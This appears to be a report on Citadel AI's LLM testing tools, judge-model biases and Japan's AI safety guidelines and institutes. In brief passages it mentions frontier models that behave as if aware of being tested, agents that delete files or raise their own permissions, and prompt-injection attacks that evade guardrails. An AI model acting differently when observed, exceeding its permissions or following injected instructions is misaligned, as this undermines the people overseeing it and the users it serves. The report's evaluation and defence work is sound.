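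Judge models do worse on criteria that call for more taste. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes a judge model, GPT-5.4, that rated suggestions for improving software and approved 43% of those it should have rejected. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked it to be more conservative raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Switching to the newer GPT-5.5 helped more, raising kappa to 0.59, compared with 0.72 among experts. Both changes are examples of Song's revision step.

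Even a judge model that agrees closely with people can mislead a team comparing two versions of a chatbot. Suppose the new version writes longer replies, and the judge model scores longer replies slightly higher. It may match people closely on most replies and still favour the new version every time. Because its scores contain little random noise, this small, steady bias will show up in a statistical test as a real improvement. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a biased judge model with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time, against the intended 5%. Arawjo recommends always correcting the scores with human labels. By his rule of thumb, a judge model with a kappa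 below 0.41 isn't worth using for such comparisons, and the kappa in the refund example is just below that.

Biases of this kind are common. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Four of the five strongly favoured the formatted version, choosing it in 73% to 97% of a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 57% for two human raters. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score by adding bullet points. The order of the answers, a well-known problem in older models, made almost no difference. By default, LangCheck guards against order effects by asking the judge model twice, with the answers swapped, and returning a score only if the verdicts match. This does not correct for formatting bias. Soumik tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer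 ones may behave differently.

Judge models also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without labels showing which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models were biased towards their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. The study compares models with one another and not with doctors, so it doesn't show which rankings were right. Still, a company whose chatbot runs on one developer's model has reason to choose a judge model from another, and LangCheck supports judge models from several developers.

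People's standards also change as they evaluate outputs. 劉 cites a 2024 experiment in which participants kept adding criteria as they found new kinds of error, and reinterpreted existing ones as they read more outputs. Labels from the first day of a project may no longer reflect what the same people think a month later. Citadel AI's answer is to keep improving the evaluation along with the chatbot. This is sensible, but it means the team has to relabel some outputs, and scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

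### Knowing when to trust a verdict

One way to limit the damage from a judge model's mistakes is to rely on it only when it is likely to be right. For pairwise comparisons in English, LangCheck can calculate a confidence score with a method from Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2024). It adds five randomly chosen examples of human preferences to the prompt and records the probability that the judge model gives to each answer being better. It does this five times, with new examples each time, to simulate five people with different preferences, and averages the results. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, the confidence in A is 0.80.

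Asking a model directly how confident it is works less well than using simulated annotators. On a set of general chatbot questions, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, but its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, usually too high. Simulated annotators reduced the average error to about 10 points.

Jung and colleagues then used 500 human-labelled cases to find how high the confidence had to be for a chosen level of agreement. Cases below that threshold went to a stronger model or stayed undecided. With a target of 90% agreement on text summaries, the system decided 56% of cases, left the rest undecided, and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it had to decide every case.

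LangCheck supplies only the confidence score, so users have to set the threshold and decide what happens to doubtful cases. The documentation also suggests using about 1,000 human preferences, at least ten times as many labels as Song's procedure calls for. The feature therefore suits a large company with years of customer ratings better than a team just starting out.

### Why test and monitor

Song told Practical AI that companies need both testing and monitoring. A team might require good answers to 80% or 90% of its test questions before release, but real customers will ask other questions, so the team should score those answers too. Because attackers will also try forms of prompt injection that nobody tested, Song suggested adding a guardrail even to a model that resists 90% of attacks. A guardrail that stops 80% of attacks would let only 2% succeed if the two defences failed independently,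 but they probably don't, because an attack that fools the chatbot may also fool a judge model of a similar kind.

Monitoring is also useful because some frontier models in 2026 produce output suggesting that they are being tested, which makes test results a weaker guide to behaviour in use. Kobayashi argued that conditions change after release, and such changes can also make a metric outdated. If a retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the judge prompt, the monitor will pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Software updates can also affect scores, as Citadel AI warned when it rewrote the built-in judge prompts for LangCheck 0.8.0. A team should therefore check its metrics against fresh human labels from time to time, and whenever it changes the judge model or the prompt.

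Song thinks large companies, which are Citadel AI's main customers, need more of this testing and monitoring than start-ups do. A start-up has no brand or existing business to protect, so it can release a prototype and improve it quickly, whereas a large company wants thorough testing first, then monitoring and perhaps guardrails. That is a reasonable account of the risk to the company, but a customer who loses money to bad refund advice is harmed just as much if the seller is small. A start-up offering medical advice may need more testing than a bank with a chatbot that gives branch opening hours. A better reason for Song's conclusion is that large companies usually have more users, so the same error rate harms more people.

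## Work with Japan's quality guidelines and safety bodies, 2023–2026

Japan has no general law specifying how thoroughly companies must test AI systems. The government relies mainly on voluntary guidelines. Citadel AI has tried to influence these guidelines as well as sell tools to the companies that read them. In 2025 the government began paying Citadel AI to help write some of them.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, and its communications ministry jointly publish the main guidelines for AI businesses. AIST, a national research institute, writes more detailed guidelines on quality, and NEDO, a public agency, funds research. The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) develops evaluation methods and supports government policy. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart, according to AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026).

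### Japan's approach after the AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which gives the government a framework for promoting AI research and use, took full effect on 1 September 2025. In December, the cabinet adopted a national plan to encourage innovation while managing risks. The voluntary guidelines remain central to Japan's approach. AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) contrasts this "soft law" approach with the EU's binding rules and with the US strategy, which avoids regulation and centres on competitiveness.

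Japan lies between the EU and the US on that comparison, but it is closer to the US on whether customers have to test, which is the question that matters most to a testing company. A Japanese retailer that releases an untested chatbot breaks no general AI testing rule, though it may break consumer or privacy law. Citadel AI therefore has to persuade its Japanese customers that testing is worth the money, and official guidance can help it do that.

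### The 2023 hearing at METI

On 3 February 2023, Citadel AI presented its views to a METI expert group on putting AI principles into practice. Citadel AI listed four safeguards in its slides:

- written policies and procedures that set out who is responsible for what;
- a channel through which users can report errors and seek redress;
- a system that monitors the model continuously and raises alerts;
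- audits of the model or algorithm.

The company ticked the first two as covered and put question marks beside monitoring and audits. It argued that manual checks are too slow and that retraining a model can introduce new faults.

The argument is plausible, since a company can write a policy in a week but has to keep checking a model for as long as it runs. But the slides contain no survey or other evidence for the ticks and question marks, and the two gaps are the ones Radar and Lens were designed to fill. The slides list Song's and Kobayashi's email addresses as contacts but don't name a speaker, so the argument is best treated as the company's and not as Song's alone. The hearing shows that METI wanted to hear from the company, but not that it agreed with the argument.

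### What AIST asks of developers

AIST published the first edition of its Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline in 2020 and the fourth in 2023. The guideline covers a system's whole life and sets out the work and checks needed to meet a service's quality requirements, according to AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026). AIST's Yutaka Oiwa (2026) reports in *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* that the committee behind it has met almost every week since 2018. He adds that its members include quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies.

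With ordinary software, engineers write a specification, build a program to match it and test the program against it. Machine learning is often most useful where this process is hardest to follow. 小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 (2022) point out in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* that some modern systems have such complex functions that even writing a proper specification is difficult. Developers cannot simply apply the old quality methods to these systems.

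The guideline puts data between the specification and the model. In *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤*, Oiwa (2026) summarises this approach in three steps: developers build data that matches the specification, build the model from that data, and design tests that match the data's structure. They also have to control the process throughout.

For example, a specification might require an X-ray model to work on two scanners, for both sexes and in three age groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 kinds of case, and the developer needs enough scans of each for both training and testing. If only eight of 1,000 test scans are of women over 70 and come from the newer scanner, the developer should collect more of that kind.

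Lens's subgroup tests fit this method well, and Radar's monitoring corresponds to the later part of the system's life. But the software cannot write the specification. If the hospital also treats children and nobody included them in the specification or the data, a subgroup test will not reveal the omission. AIST does not appear to have certified Lens against the guideline, so the similarity in method is not an endorsement.

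Language models break the chain that the guideline relies on. A retailer that builds a chatbot on another company's model did not choose the training data, and the model's developer never saw the retailer's specification. Oiwa explains that AIST's 2025 guideline for generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン*, therefore has companies add guardrails that match their own specification. Song similarly advises putting a guardrail around even a fairly resistant model. That 2025 guideline states that even its normative provisions apply only to companies that choose to adopt it.

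Song's colleagues gave the company's known talks at AIST events. The chief operating officer, Matsuba, spoke in March and July 2024, the engineer Asei Sugiyama in November 2024 and September 2025, and Kobayashi in October 2025. In the March 2024 slides, Citadel AI divided AI risks into legal, organisational and technical ones, and offered its products for the technical ones. The talks gave the company access to a specialist audience, but they are weak evidence of AIST's opinion of the products. By the last two talks, AIST and Citadel AI were partners in the same research project.

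### The NEDO project

METI planned that project in January 2025, and NEDO invited bids in February. NEDO budgeted about 1.4 billion yen for one fiscal year and committed to paying all the costs (NEDO, 2025, *「AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発」公募説明資料*). That is more than twice the 620 million yen Citadel AI had raised in its two funding rounds, but it had to cover every participant. Neither NEDO nor Citadel AI appears to have published the company's share.

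The project had three strands:

- Evaluation technology: a "yardstick" for the safety of data, models and complete systems, including prototype tools and requirements for benchmark datasets.
- Everyday life: methods for evaluating products such as AI that extends people's physical or mental abilities, with a test environment that imitates real settings and trials on at least five products or services.
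- Guidance and standards: safety criteria, practical explanations for companies, and contributions to international standards.

NEDO accepted only bids that covered all three. Outside experts reviewed the bids before a NEDO committee made the final choice. The criteria included novelty, experience with evaluation and standards, and a plan for working with the Japan AI Safety Institute. NEDO chose AIST, Citadel AI and another company, Corpy, according to its list of contractors. Oiwa led the project, which ran from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* lists the University of Tokyo, the University of the Ryukyus, Nagoya University and Tokyo University of Science as subcontractors.

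Citadel AI says its role was to set out evaluation criteria that reflected industry's needs, write a practical guide for companies with customer-facing applications, and develop and check metrics. Winning the contract is better evidence of competence than giving a talk, because experts reviewed the bid. However, the joint bid included a national research institute, and NEDO's list does not show how many competitors it beat. NEDO was also paying for research, not recommending Lens.

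### What the interviews found

Citadel AI interviewed 28 companies for the guide that it considered advanced users of generative AI. It wanted to know why a demonstration is easy to build but a working service is hard. Sugiyama presented an early version, *生成AI活用の実践解説 (速報版)*, in September 2025, and Kobayashi summarised the findings in October.

In the October slides, Citadel AI reports that projects tended to succeed when senior managers treated AI governance as their own responsibility and also promoted the use of AI. The successful companies typically turned general principles into detailed guidelines and then into checklists. They also tended to set up specialist teams with clear roles, sometimes placing one between the staff who build AI systems and the staff who control risk, and to start with a small, real project, adding detail as they learned. At the games company Sega, the responsible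 team built trust by answering any question staff brought to it, and it also tracked new features in AI products.

The companies also faced similar difficulties. Many had one small team to cover the whole organisation. The team could not carry out every technical check by hand and did not know how much checking was enough. It could update its rules quickly, but other employees did not always read them.

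This advice is sensible, but the interviews cannot show that following it causes success. Citadel AI deliberately chose advanced companies, and the slides don't define success or compare these companies with others whose projects failed, which may also have had committed managers and long checklists. The interviewer also sells a product for companies with too few people to test by hand. The interviews are more useful as a record of what experienced teams find difficult.

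Part of Citadel AI's job was to develop metrics, but the company concluded that general-purpose metrics were hard to create because each use of AI needs different criteria. It decided to build its own AI agent for the project and publish the whole process, including the test data, so that other companies would have a concrete example to start from.

Citadel AI announced the finished guide and a set of case studies on 3 April 2026, according to Washinmura's *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project*, a machine-written summary from a Japanese news service. The wider results followed on 28 May. Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration* (2026), a translation of the joint press release, describes guidelines and evaluation protocols that help developers identify risks and plan countermeasures from design through to operation. Washinmura's *An AI Safety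 Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) reports that they include methods for evaluating AI in health care and daily life.

The main result was AIST's guideline for multimodal AI, which it defines as systems that take in images and text and reply mostly in text. These systems have to relate images to text, and the guideline divides this ability into four levels. Developers decide which level their product needs, then follow the steps for that level at each stage of the system's life. The worked examples are captioning images, inspecting ageing infrastructure and moderating social media. Like AIST's earlier guidelines, it is voluntary. AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) states that the experts on its committee contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

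### Sugiyama's worked example

Citadel AI's most detailed public advice from this period is in *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, a quality management consortium hosted by AIST. In it, Sugiyama returns to the company's NISA chatbot and the user who wants help with a comic about cheating the investment limit.

Sugiyama first had a judge model score the chatbot's reply with a standard prompt that covers only relevance. The reply got full marks because the chatbot had done what the user asked. With the company's more detailed prompt, the judge model gave the same reply a zero. Sugiyama then copied that prompt's rules and examples of unacceptable replies into the chatbot's instructions. Given the same request, the chatbot declined, explained that each person may hold only one account, and suggested a story about using NISA properly.

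This is only one case, and the chatbot and the judge model ended up with the same rules. If those rules gave the wrong investment limit, the chatbot would repeat the mistake and the judge model would approve it.

Once a chatbot is in use, cost is probably the main obstacle to scoring its replies with a judge model. Sugiyama warns that the scoring could double a service's running costs. Speed is a smaller problem. Sugiyama calculates that a judge model that takes ten seconds per reply can score 8,640 replies a day if it handles them one at a time. The company with 10,000 employees in the earlier example from 劉 would produce 50,000 exchanges a day, which six judge models running in parallel could handle.

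His solution is to check in layers. Simple rules scan every exchange for items such as banned words and credit card numbers, and small language models or a judge model examine what the rules flag. This saves money, but the request about the comic might contain no banned word and never reach the judge model. A random sample of the remaining exchanges would help catch such cases.

Sugiyama also says that investigating why an AI agent failed can conflict with privacy. Engineers need a record of every tool the agent used and every result it received. In a health application, that record may include medical details that the user expected the software to use but not an engineer to read. He recommends deciding in advance what the record should leave out.

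### The Japan AI Safety Institute

AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), an overview of its guide to evaluating AI safety, briefly describes Citadel AI's product and four other tools that the institute surveyed while preparing the guide, including Inspect from the British institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore. The institute does not rank or recommend any of them, so the listing shows only that it considered the product relevant. Citadel AI says it also contributes to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the AI Alliance, a group associated with Meta and IBM, but taking part in them is not an endorsement either.

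The guide originally had ten criteria, including privacy, fairness and control of harmful output. In July 2026 the institute added another, observation and control, for AI agents that act on their own. The new criterion covers, for example, whether a company can detect and stop an agent that deletes files or gives itself more permissions.

In September 2025, the institute released a free tool based on the guide. It puts 258 questions to a chatbot and uses a judge model to compare each reply with the expected kind of answer. People then answer 92 more questions about matters that a chatbot's replies cannot reveal, such as who is responsible for the system. The tool gives a score for each of the ten criteria but no pass mark, because a level that is safe for one use may be unsafe for another. The institute intends it mainly for comparing a system before and after a change.

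Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. If the 258 questions were spread evenly, each criterion would have about 26, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Asking the same questions before and after a change makes the comparison more precise, but a gain of two or three points would still be unconvincing.

Citadel AI joined the task force that reviewed the tool, along with NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Preferred Networks and others. The group met six times between October 2025 and March 2026, with no lead company, and its members tried the tool themselves. This was a more active role than being listed in the guide, but the report doesn't attribute opinions to individual companies, so we can't tell what Citadel AI contributed. The company had a commercial interest in the subject, since the tool is free, anyone may adapt it, and it overlaps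 with Lens.

The task force's main finding was that companies do not know what to evaluate or when they have evaluated enough. They face many overlapping frameworks, and even the term "AI safety" has no settled meaning. Spending on safety is also hard to justify internally, because when it works, nothing happens. AISI Japan reports that members wanted a short list of essential checks, with further checks for riskier uses.

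This supports what Citadel AI had told METI three years earlier about uncertainty over testing. The task force's view would be weak confirmation on its own, because Citadel AI was a member and several other members sell AI services. But the task force also consulted four outsiders (a law professor, two practising lawyers and a director of an industry association), and all four described the same uncertainty.

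Members found several technical gaps in the tool:

- It sees only a system's inputs and outputs, so it can't tell whether a bad reply came from the model, a document search or another component.
- It asks single questions, while some attacks work gradually over a long conversation.
- Its fixed questions cannot cover risks that their authors did not foresee.
- It relies on a judge model for its scores, and members suggested combining several.

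They also warned that asking each question once can be misleading, because a chatbot may answer differently the next time. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one in ten identical requests will pass a single test 90% of the time. Ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. Asking all 258 questions 29 times would take nearly 7,500 requests, so it makes sense to repeat only the questions that test for the most dangerous failures.

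The group left the improvements for 2026 onwards. Its most consequential suggestion was that a later version of the tool could produce legal evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. That would give companies a strong reason to test even without a law that requires it, but also a reason to choose easy tests and stop once they had a good score. The evidence would therefore be worth much more if someone other than the developer chose the questions, or at least checked that they matched how people actually use the system.
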